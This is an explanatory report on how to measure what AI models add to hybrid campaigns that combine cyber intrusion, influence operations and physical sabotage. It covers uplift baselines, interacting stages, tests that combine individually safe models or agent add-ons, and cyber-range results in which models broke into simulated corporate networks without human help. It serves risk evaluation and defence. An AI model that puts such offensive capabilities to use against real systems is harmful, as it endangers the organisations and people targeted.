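# Measuring what AI adds to hybrid campaigns

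## Hybrid campaigns and the question of what AI adds

A hybrid campaign coordinates several methods, such as computer intrusion, propaganda, economic pressure and physical sabotage, to pursue one political or criminal aim, usually short of open war. States, armed groups and criminals all run such campaigns. Security writers use the term "threat actor" for any person, group or state that carries out or intends a harmful operation.

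Threat actors can now add artificial intelligence (AI) models to hybrid campaigns. These models can write text, produce images and work with computer code, and some run as agents, which take actions with software tools over many steps instead of only answering questions. AI's effect on a campaign is difficult to establish because AI is one part among several. Most safety tests examine a single model on its own, without the skilled people, ready-made software and physical access that it would be combined with in practice. Readers of such a test may overlook what AI makes possible in combination with these resources, or expect effects that another part of the operation would prevent.

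### Where the term comes from

The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE), based in Helsinki, helps EU and NATO countries study these threats and train for them. *Hybrid threats*, the centre's introduction to the subject, defines a hybrid threat as an action in which a state or other actor tries to weaken or damage a target by combining military and civilian means, some open and some hidden.

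A longer version, which Clingendael's *Hybrid threats searching for a definition* reproduces alongside the EU and NATO definitions, adds several conditions. The action must be coordinated and synchronised, target the systemic vulnerabilities of democratic states and institutions, and seek to influence their decisions. It must also exploit "the thresholds of detection and attribution", which means the attacker tries to stay below the point at which the victim notices or can show who was responsible. Coordination matters most here, because a power cut and a false rumour in the same week make a hybrid campaign only if someone planned them together.

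The American idea behind this is older and more military. Robert Walker's 1998 master's thesis described a US Marine unit as a hybrid force for hybrid wars, and General James Mattis used the term in public in September 2005. Frank Hoffman, a researcher working with the US Marine Corps, then built a theory around it in *Conflict in the 21st Century* (2007). He expected future adversaries to mix conventional weapons, irregular tactics, terrorism and crime, and to direct them together on the same battlefield "to achieve synergistic effects". His main example was Hezbollah's fight against Israel in the summer of 2006.

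Hoffman distinguished this from what the historian Thomas Huber had called compound war, in which regular and irregular forces serve one strategy but fight mostly apart. In Spain, British regulars contested Napoleon's hold on the major cities while Spanish guerrillas harassed his supply lines. The guerrillas forced the French to disperse and the regular army forced them to concentrate, so each force made the other more effective. Hoffman expected the different kinds of fighting to merge in one force, and he thought Huber's description was too loose for such wars. But it often fits today's campaigns better, since the people who break into a network and the people who damage a building don't ever have to meet.

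The meaning of "hybrid" changed as the term spread. Bahenský (2025), in *Conceptual Quality in Security and Defence Practice*, dates its "meteoric rise" to Russia's annexation of Crimea. The EU's 2016 framework on hybrid threats, which Clingendael quotes, placed them below the threshold of formally declared war, whereas Hoffman's concept was about the battlefield. Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 partly brought the military element back. According to EPRS (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the invasion showed that covert operations and conventional force can belong to one strategy.

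### Whether anyone can measure something so broad

Many specialists dislike the term "hybrid". Csernatoni and Wanless (2026), in *Assessing Information Ecosystems*, call it a catchall for nearly any destabilising action, from drones to election interference. They accept it as policy shorthand but argue that, as an analytical tool, it conflates hostile action, fragile infrastructure and political trouble of a democracy's own making. An analyst who uses one label for all three no longer has to specify who is disturbing what, over what period and with what result. An analysis from the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES) similarly criticises the habit of calling every cyberattack or disinformation campaign "hybrid warfare".

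The official documents support the critics. Clingendael found that the EU's 2016 framework covered disinformation, food security, radicalisation and even the diversification of energy suppliers. The joint EU–NATO proposals of 2016 and 2017 put cyber security under a separate heading from hybrid threats. A researcher who counted "hybrid incidents" using the EU framework would get a different total from one who used the joint proposals, and neither could tell whether AI had raised the number.

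This is a good reason to narrow the term, though perhaps not to drop it. Bahenský points out that it is reasonable to change a definition when researchers need to identify cases in data. Scholars who count civil wars over long periods, for example, may set a cut-off at a thousand deaths a year, although no government would change its policy because the toll had risen from 999 to 1,001. A definition for measuring what AI adds should likewise use only features that an investigator could in principle observe.

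In this report, a hybrid campaign uses at least two kinds of means (cyber, information, physical or economic) under common direction and for one political or criminal aim. A lone computer intrusion does not qualify, however serious, and neither does a series of unrelated incidents that happens to suit a hostile state. This definition is broader than Hybrid CoE's in one respect, because the target may be a company or a hospital as well as a democratic state.

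The narrower sense makes clear what the question is about, but it is still hard to apply. Careful attackers hide common direction, so investigators will sometimes miss a campaign and sometimes mistake coincidence for one.

### What AI joins

*The landscape of Hybrid Threats*, a model that Hybrid CoE developed with the European Commission, describes hybrid threats in terms of actors and their objectives, the tools they use, the domains they can compromise and the phases of their action. In this model, AI is a tool that has its effect alongside others. Among those, human operators, existing malware, influence operations and physical access are especially important here.

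Human operators are the people who set the aim, choose where to spend effort, do the skilled work and decide when to stop. Their skills and resources differ enormously. oiip's *Hybrid Threats, the role of AI and EU responses* (2026), an Austrian institute's summary of a panel discussion, includes a contribution on the use of AI by Islamic State, al-Qaeda and parts of the far right. These groups have very different resources from a state intelligence service. A model might give a beginner knowledge they lack, or save an expert an afternoon's work. These are different kinds of help and need different tests.

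Malware is software written to spy on, damage or take control of computers. A lot of it already exists, and threat actors can reuse it without AI. If a group uses a model in part of an operation and then releases malware it has had for years, not all of the damage from that malware is due to AI. AI's share is whatever changed because of the model, which might be more victims, a quicker start or nothing.

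An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what people believe or how they act. These operations also rely heavily on older parts, including accounts, outlets and themes that an audience already recognises. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* contrasts how China and Russia add AI to these parts. China's strong domestic AI industry allows state-linked actors to tailor content, monitor on a large scale and target foreign audiences. Russia has weaker AI capabilities of its own and relies on widely available tools to amplify its established tactics. We could therefore infer little about what AI adds for one country from an estimate for the other.

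Physical access means having a person or device present where something is to happen. A model running in a data centre cannot supply this by itself, so somebody has to go there. In *From Human Proxies to Autonomous Adaptation*, an October 2026 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Ahana Datta Fasel writes about Russia's use of disposable sabotage networks and argues that AI agents able to adapt by themselves could make that approach cheaper and more persistent. This is a forecast about cost and persistence, and people would still carry out the sabotage. People get caught or fail, as they did in the August 2026 operation at Leipzig airport with which the commentary opens.

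### The Hybrid CoE analysis of 2026

Hybrid CoE's *Artificial intelligence in hybrid threat operations* (2026), by Tinna Þuríður Sigurðardóttir of the Central Bank of Iceland and Martin Cvetko of NATO's cyber defence centre, starts with AI. It sorts what AI does for hostile actors into three clusters of capability, each described with two verbs.

They label the cluster for shaping societal perception "generate and amplify". It covers making and spreading material, so it belongs with influence operations. The cluster for penetrating digital systems, "probe and exploit", covers finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, where AI is used alongside skilled intruders and existing malware. The remaining cluster, for directing effort, is "sense and target", which covers learning what is going on and deciding where to act.

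Directing effort is the least familiar of these contributions and possibly the most important for hybrid campaigns. A model that helps its user decide which component to use, and where, could affect every component, including physical action, which has no cluster of its own, whereas a model that writes a false news story improves only one. Directing effort is also the hardest contribution to observe from outside. Investigators can recover malware or a fabricated video, but a decision made with AI's help may leave no trace in what the victim sees.

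Sigurðardóttir and Cvetko conclude that AI "structurally alters existing threats" as well as adding tools, while their subtitle describes AI as empowering the existing adversarial playbook. The two ideas are compatible but would need different evidence. If AI mainly strengthens the old playbook, familiar operations should become more numerous or cheaper. A structural change should produce something different, such as a small group managing a combination of means that only a state could manage before. The centre's Strategic Analyses are short papers that explain processes and highlight trends. The three clusters are useful for deciding where to look, but measuring the effect in each requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI.

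### Uplift and baseline

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better an actor does with AI than it would without it. The baseline is how well the actor would do without AI, using all the people, tools and information it already has.

Suppose a volunteer is making a leaflet for a school fair. With last year's leaflet, a search engine and a neighbour who knows something about layout, she would need three hours. With an AI model, she produces an equally good leaflet in one hour. Her baseline is three hours and her uplift is the two hours saved. It would be a mistake to credit the model with the whole leaflet, because she would have made one without it.

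The neighbour, who designs leaflets for a living, does the same job in three quarters of an hour with or without the same model, so his uplift is nil. Uplift therefore depends on the person and the task as well as the model, and a figure for "the uplift of model X" means little unless we know who used it and for what. Baselines also change over time. If the volunteer had already been using a free older model, the fair comparison for a new one would be the leaflet she made with the old one.

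Researchers face the same issues when they study threat actors, but with worse information. Nobody outside a hostile intelligence service knows exactly what it can do without AI. Researchers therefore have to assume a baseline or find a stand-in for it, and a poor choice can make the same model look dangerous or harmless.

### Three questions that people often confuse

People arguing about AI and security can easily confuse three questions: what a model can do, what a person can do with it, and how much harm a whole campaign does. The school fair has a version of each. We can ask the model for a leaflet and judge the result, see whether the volunteer works faster or better with the model, or count the money the fair raises. That money also depends on the weather, the number of stalls and the size of the playground. If the playground fills up every year, space is the bottleneck, the stage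 that most limits success, and a better leaflet brings in nothing extra. If hardly anyone has heard of the fair, the leaflet might greatly increase the money raised.

In security, the results for models, people and campaigns come in different units, and there is no fixed way to convert one into another. A model gets a score on a set of tasks, while people have success rates and completion times. A campaign has consequences, such as money stolen, days without a service or people hurt, which depend on the defenders as much as on the attackers.

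A model may score well on intrusion tasks and still add little for a team that is already good at them. A low score can understate what a model adds, because a patient user can break a job into pieces, correct the errors and get more out of the model than it would achieve by itself. Inferring the effect on a campaign from the effect on the people running it is just as uncertain. Faster intrusion does not help a group whose plan is waiting for someone to get inside a building, but modest assistance could matter a great deal at the stage that is holding up the plan.

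When an agent carries out most of a task, the first two questions, what the model can do and what its user can do with it, start to look like the same question. They remain distinct for hybrid campaigns because somebody still has to choose the aim and use the other means. Agents don't help answer the question about harm.

The available evidence consists of several kinds of comparison. Tests of models compare a model's output with a set standard or with other models' output. Trials with people compare participants who have AI with similar participants who do not. Experiments on influence compare people who have seen AI-made material with people who have seen something else, or nothing. Investigators use records of real operations to compare a case in which an actor used AI with earlier cases, or with their own judgement of how it would have gone without AI. Exercises compare players' decisions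 under different conditions, and numerical models compare the harm calculated under different sets of assumptions.

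## Why tests of separate parts can misjudge the whole

Tests of models, and many of the trials and experiments, examine one part of an operation. Researchers who doubt that such results tell us much about a whole campaign usually argue from three premises: harm comes from the whole operation, the value of each part depends on the others, and a test of one part either holds the others fixed or leaves them out. If all three are true, the test result does not necessarily put a limit on the risk from the whole operation.

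The claim is "need not" rather than "cannot" because the premises fit some operations and tests better than others, and a test can err in either direction.

### Where the harm comes from

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a model's safety depends largely on where and how people use it. They give the example of a fraudulent email, which can read exactly like an ordinary work email because the harm is in the linked web page or attachment, which the model never sees. To be sure that a model never helped with such fraud, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

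They grant some exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce it. They also exempt copyrighted text that a model has memorised and repeats. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the person consented. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that training models to refuse harmful requests can still slow down casual attackers.

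These exceptions hardly affect hybrid campaigns, which by definition combine several means. Agents are a more serious difficulty. The email example works because the model receives a single request and no information about the plan. An agent that carries out many steps of the same plan may receive enough information to identify the plan's purpose, and then the model's behaviour matters more than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. But the agent still won't have information about what people are doing elsewhere, in a building or on the phone.

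Engineers who study industrial disasters have long held a similar view. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies their work to AI. It treats safety as a property of the whole system of people and machines, in which one person's bad decision leads to an accident only if the system's structure allows it. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI by estimated risk, defines risk as expected harm over a given period, which depends on how likely each harmful outcome is and how bad it would be. Under that definition, a model's test score matters only if it changes the likelihood or severity of harm.

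### A worked example

Suppose an operation has two stages, A and B, and needs both to succeed. The stages are independent, so success at one does not change the odds at the other. Each succeeds with probability 0.2, so the whole operation succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or one time in 25.

Now suppose AI raises A to 0.4, which raises the whole to 0.08. If something else raises B to 0.4 without AI, the whole also rises to 0.08. With both improvements, it reaches 0.16. Each improvement alone adds 0.04, for a total of 0.08, but together they add 0.12. The extra 0.04 occurs only when both improvements are made.

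The algebra shows where it comes from. If A starts at *a* and gains *x*, and B starts at *b* and gains *y*, the total gain is

(*a* + *x*)(*b* + *y*) − *ab* = *bx* + *ay* + *xy*.

The term *bx* is the gain from AI alone, and *ay* is the gain from the other means alone. The term *xy* appears only when both are present, so two teams could each measure one improvement perfectly, add their results, and still miss a third of the joint gain.

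The share of the 0.12 due to AI has no single right value, because it depends on which means came first. If the other means was already in place, AI took the operation from 0.08 to 0.16, a contribution of 0.08. If AI came first, its contribution is 0.04. An analyst could average the two figures and credit each means with 0.06, but only as a bookkeeping convention.

AI and the other means are complements here, because each is worth more when the other is present. They would be substitutes if the operation needed only one of the two stages. Its chance of success would then start at 0.36, rise to 0.52 with either improvement and reach 0.64 with both. A tester who added the two separate gains would get 0.32, which overestimates the joint gain of 0.28.

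### Ratios and differences

Whether AI and the other means seem to interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Epidemiologists know this problem from studying people exposed to two causes of the same disease. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a 2007 guide, explains that researchers can express an effect as a difference between two risks or as a ratio of one to the other. In the worked example, each improvement doubles the chance of success and the two together quadruple it. Since 2 × 2 = 4, the ratios show no interaction, but measured as differences, the combined gain is 0.04 larger than the sum of the separate gains.

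This matters because Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend measuring uplift mainly as a ratio, which is what people achieve with AI divided by what they achieve without it. The ratio is easy to understand and lets researchers compare tasks with different units. But in the example, the ratio is 2 whether AI adds 0.04 or 0.08. If people never succeed without AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given someone a new ability, which is reasonable, though that person might still succeed only one time in a thousand.

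Researchers can also miss a large effect if they measure the ratio for each stage separately. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning trials around the smallest effect that would worry safety experts, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success at each of three independent stages that an operation needs. Each stage would have a ratio of 2, well below five, but the ratio for the whole operation would be 8.

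For decisions about harm, absolute differences are usually a better guide than percentage changes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes this point by comparing a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks with a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The first would mean far more additional deaths.

### Bottlenecks and existing tools

The cases in the table below differ only in the rest of the operation. In each one, a test of A shows the same improvement, from 0.2 with no tools at all to 0.4 with AI.

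| Rest of the operation | Whole without AI | Whole with AI | AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B succeeds with probability 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Another means has raised B to 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| B is a severe bottleneck, at 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| B is 0.2, and an existing tool already gives A = 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The test result is correct every time, yet the amount AI adds to the whole ranges from nothing to 0.08.

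In the third row, the AI performs as well as before, but B fails 99 times in 100. Economists see the same pattern in ordinary work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a series of steps and finds that the gain from automating one step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it. The gains come only once AI is good enough to make it worthwhile to automate several adjacent steps together. If attackers' work is similar, steady improvement in a model could make little difference for a while and then a large one.

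Researchers use "bottleneck" to mean different things. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a stage that demands a lot of time, effort or knowledge from the attacker. The team, at Google DeepMind, studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical kinds of attack, and used incident data and expert interviews to find the hard stages. They argue that the main danger is AI sharply reducing the resources needed for stages that only well-resourced groups could once carry out. This is a good way to choose what to test, but the stage that takes the most resources isn't always the one that most limits success. A well-resourced group may get through that stage nearly every time and still fail at one that takes far fewer resources.

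Bottlenecks also move. Once AI has raised A to 0.9, improving A further can add very little, and B becomes the bottleneck to monitor.

In the last row of the table, the AI could raise A from 0.2 to 0.4, but the actor already has a tool that does the same, so the real uplift is zero. A test that used an unaided beginner as the baseline would show a doubling. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) judges that a freely downloadable model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. It also says that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

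Deciding what belongs in the baseline is often hard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* asks whether it should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own models or only its competitors'. If everyone compares a new model only with the last one, large changes can go unnoticed. For example, if each of four releases raises A by 0.05, from 0.2 to 0.4 in all, while B stays at 0.2, each release adds only 0.01 to the whole. That may look acceptable, but after the fourth release the operation succeeds twice as often as it did at the start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" problem. Evaluators can avoid it by keeping a fixed baseline, which shows the total change, as well as a current one, which shows what the latest release adds.

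### What the independence assumption hides

Multiplying probabilities is only valid if the stages are independent, and in real operations they often aren't. The same skilled team may be good at both stages, or the same alert defender may stop both. If stages A and B each succeed with probability 0.4, the chance that both succeed could be anything from 0, if they never succeed together, to 0.4, if they always do. If the stages are independent, it is 0.16. We cannot determine where in that range the true probability falls by testing A and B separately.

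Improving one stage may also make the other harder. Suppose AI doubles A to 0.4 but puts the defender on guard, so that B falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The whole stays at 0.04, even though a test of A alone would show a big improvement.

The example also allows only one attempt. If an actor could make fifty independent attempts, each with a 0.04 chance of success, the chance of at least one success would already be about 87%. Either improvement would raise it to about 98%, and both would raise it to nearly 100%. Each improvement alone adds 11 percentage points, but together they add only 13. So AI and the other means, which were complements for one attempt, are substitutes over fifty. In practice attempts are rarely independent, since defenders learn and attackers get caught.

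Finally, the example doesn't account for how much harm a successful operation does. One may close a website for an hour, and another may close a hospital for a week. AI could change the amount of harm without changing the odds of success.

### Parts that pass separately

Compositional risk is risk that arises from combining parts and that testing each part alone does not reveal. Some recent papers prove that this can happen, and others count how often it does.

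In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) models a system as a set of capabilities and rules for combining them. A rule applies only when all the capabilities it needs are present. In one harmless example, travel software needs both a price and visa clearance before it can book a flight. The smallest dangerous case has three capabilities, the third of which is forbidden. One agent has the first and another has the second. Neither can reach the third alone, so a checker who examined each agent separately would pass both. Together they can reach it, because they have both capabilities the rule needs.

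The proof is simple, and Spera acknowledges that the idea is old, since security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions can add up to a harmful one. He has a provisional patent on his methods, so he has an interest in their being useful. He examined 900 records from public benchmarks of software completing tasks with several tools, and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several things at once. Because these were ordinary tasks, the figure is evidence that such dependencies are common, but it doesn't show how often they are dangerous.

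Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach a similar conclusion by another route in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They argue that agents proved safe individually can behave unsafely as a group. They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every agent with unrestricted computing tools, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. If memory and running time are limited, as they are in reality, this can be decided in principle, but doing so can take an impractical amount of computation. These results rule out a universal guarantee of safety, but particular combinations can still be tested, and the results don't show how likely harm is.

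*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) found that people could misuse models in combination even when each one had tested as safe by itself. The study measured the models' outputs, not any harm that followed.

Risky combinations are hard to count because a crude check flags far too many. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined 211,575 pairs of add-ons for AI agents in which each add-on had passed a safety check alone. An automatic scanner flagged 47,075 of the pairs, about 22%. When people audited a sample of 200 flagged cases, they upheld only about 18% after weighting. If that rate applied to all the flags, roughly 4% of the pairs would have a genuine problem. That would still be thousands of pairs, but the scanner's figure would be more than five times too high.

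### What a test leaves out

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains why a developer might test parts separately. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, and this one would show that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The developer divides that claim into smaller ones, chooses test tasks to stand in for real attacks, and starts with the easiest ways of causing harm. If the model can't help even with those, the harder ones are unlikely to be a concern.

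This can work within one field. To get from cyber risk to overall risk, the template also needs the claim that a set of individually acceptable risks does not add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues say so but leave this claim outside the scope of their template, expecting developers to rely on third-party assessments. It is the most important claim for hybrid campaigns, because a developer might have one team for cyber risks and another for influence operations, and it could be that neither assesses a campaign that uses both.

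A test of a part does limit the whole in one case. If an operation cannot succeed without stage A, it cannot succeed more often than A does. If A succeeds only one time in a hundred, the operation succeeds at most one time in a hundred, however good stage B becomes and even if the stages are not independent. But the success rate for A has to account for everything the actor might use, including skilled people and other software. A model's low score on A is not enough to establish that rate, because the actor may complete A without the model and use the model for B instead.

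Most tests leave out far more than one other stage. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise the common practice of using people only as judges. Google, for example, asked experts to assess two versions of its Gemini model on 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This assesses the answers, but not what someone could do with them. Red-teaming usually stops as soon as harmful material appears, and its reports rarely compare the result with what a determined person could do using a search engine. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that current benchmarks do not adequately support claims that a model is safe in use.

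Tests vary, however, in how much they leave out. A test that gives a model tools and a simulated network includes more of the other parts than a set of questions does, and a trial with people includes still more. Neumann (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, wants auditors to test the model itself and also follow effects through the whole chain of components and organisations around it. Doing both seems right, because without the separate test, an auditor who saw a change in the whole would struggle to say which part had caused it.

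Even a fuller test has to use safe tasks in place of harmful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers first check whether results on a safe task predict results on similar tasks, for example by requiring that the safe task explain more than a quarter of the variation in the others. A task that barely passed would leave almost three quarters of that variation unexplained, even before the rest of an operation is considered.

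### Testing a person and a model together

A test can include more of the whole by evaluating a person and a model as a team. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, call this a centaur evaluation. They wanted to encourage AI that helps workers instead of replacing them and were not writing about security, but the method suits the study of uplift.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* summarises it in a formula:

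*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

In the function *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*), *Y* is the team's performance, *K* is the amount of computing the model may use, in units of text or computing power, and *L* is the number of minutes the person spends. The function *f* is different for each model. Researchers measure the human-only baseline *f*(0, *L*), the AI-only baseline *f*(*K*, 0), and the joint result *f*(*K*, *L*). They can also ask how much *Y* would rise with one more minute of human time or a little more computing. If extra computing raises *Y* more when the person spends more time, computing and human time are complements.

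The AI-only baseline is especially useful because, without it, researchers might credit teamwork for a good result when the person had only copied the model's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the same three conditions and propose a second ratio, which divides the team's result by the better result of the person or the model working alone. A ratio above 1 means the team did better than either did alone.

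Combining people and AI often fails to make good use of their different strengths. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people and an AI on 952 questions. Always choosing the right one to trust would have raised accuracy 8.9 percentage points above the AI's. The combined system gained only 0.4 points, or 4.7% of the possible improvement. Complementary strengths help only if someone can tell when to rely on the person and when to rely on the AI. Sometimes people with a model do worse than the model alone, as the section "From advice on a screen to physical work" describes.

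The Stanford team says its centaur evaluations are still in preparation, but others have used the design. *CentaurEval* (2025), a programming benchmark, tests humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Twelve of its fifteen best participants said they used the AI to help them reason about a problem as well as to write code.

The formula leaves out most of what matters in a hybrid campaign. It has no term for other tools, so *f*(0, *L*) might describe someone with a search engine and specialist software or someone with neither. Vaccaro and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving the human-only group the tools they would normally have. The formula also has no term for physical access or for an opponent. Unlike a programming problem, which stays the same while the team works on it, a defender notices things and responds. Researchers could add these terms, but to give them values they would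 need either assumptions or an experiment much closer to a real operation. Estimates for whole attacks, such as those in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), rely on assumptions, as the section "Numerical risk models of whole operations" explains.

### Why a high score can overstate the risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), who worked at Cisco Systems, warn in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that separate tests can overstate danger, whereas other critics often worry that they miss it. They object to papers that treat a model's success on a hacking task as direct evidence of risk, because risk also depends on how often attackers would use the ability and how much damage would follow.

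How often attackers use an AI model depends on whether it saves money, lets them work on a larger scale, needs little skill and works despite existing defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes something new possible, and whether it brings in people who could not have taken part before. A model can score highly on tests and still do poorly on all of these.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda gave GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask an assistant. The models agreed to answer at least 90% of them, and their accuracy ranged from 33% to 55%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the danger as moderate, because the help made people a little faster at things they already knew how to do and did not enable complete novices to carry out an attack. The figures alone might have suggested a serious danger. The models and the rating are now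 well out of date, but the method used to reach the rating still applies.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's evidence on adoption is also dated. They looked for a rise in phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal information or money, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. An industry group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free internet domain names. Numbers then stayed roughly stable until the data end in 2024. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the emails was probably not what had limited phishing.

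The closure is a good example of a bottleneck, if the industry group was right about the cause. But the data are weak evidence that AI added nothing. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI, and the same number of emails could have deceived more people or taken less work to write. Criminals may also have been slow to adopt the technology, as the paper mentions, so a flat total in 2023 and 2024 doesn't establish what AI adds in 2026.

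Lukošiūtė and Swanda also answer an objection to their approach. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will take up, so perhaps researchers should test as many as possible and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and must choose. They point to a decade of work on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a computer. One early paper had over 18,000 citations, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which criminals had used the sophisticated versions to cause harm in a working system.

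That history is a fair warning against studying whatever is most technically interesting, but it is a less persuasive reason to test fewer abilities. A model's ability that nobody uses yet adds nothing to today's operations, but it may add a great deal once someone removes the bottleneck, and a developer who hadn't tested for it would not know the model had it.

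## Tests of a model by itself: benchmarks, cyber ranges and red teams

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models, often before their release. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where models or people can attempt attacks without harming real systems. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. AISI had reported the first success by any model on a weakly defended range only that April.

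What we can infer about a threat actor from such results depends on what the testers supplied and left out, and on the kind of attacker they had in mind.

### From questions to whole networks

In the simplest tests, testers put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers automatically, which AISI describes as a common way to assess a model quickly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, gives the example of 322 questions that virologists with PhDs wrote to test practical laboratory knowledge. Automated tests like this are broad and easy to repeat, but Zhang notes that they represent the back-and-forth of real misuse poorly. A good score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not whether a particular person could act on it.

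In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a practice system to reach a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would usually need to complete them. Of the 70 tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the 18 easiest are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the 8 hardest are for experts with at least ten years' experience. In 2023 the best models could complete apprentice-level tasks, and AISI found that by 2025 they had started to complete expert-level ones.

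These grades describe a model's abilities, not its user's. If a model can do an expert's task, its user may not need an expert's skill for that task, but still has to know that the task is worth doing and what to do with the result.

A cyber range comes closer to a whole intrusion, because the model has to plan, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary and try to get harmful help or behaviour out of the model. This tests the model and doesn't measure how much better the specialists perform with it.

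### Results on the ranges

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI planted no route to success, so the models had to find their own. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time it was used.

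The older ranges are The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, covers Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reports the first success on Cooling Tower. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

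| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. The Mythos Preview results come from a later version than the one AISI tested in April, so a model's score can change substantially without a new product release.

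If two models each had a true success rate of about 45%, ten runs of each would produce a gap of three or more successes, like the one between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, about a quarter of the time by chance. The difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is much harder to attribute to chance, although even twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate of about 80%.

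Counting only complete successes also hides partial progress. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. AISI points out that these averages do not show why a model stopped. It may have lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

### The size of the computing budget

A model's score depends heavily on how much computing the testers allow. They usually count it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. The institute's usual limit for a range is 100 million.

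Researchers can express the effect of a larger token budget as a change in a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. When AISI raised the budget on its capture-the-flag tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress over the past year looked about 60% faster at the larger budget. A tight budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model that fails under one may simply have run out of tokens.

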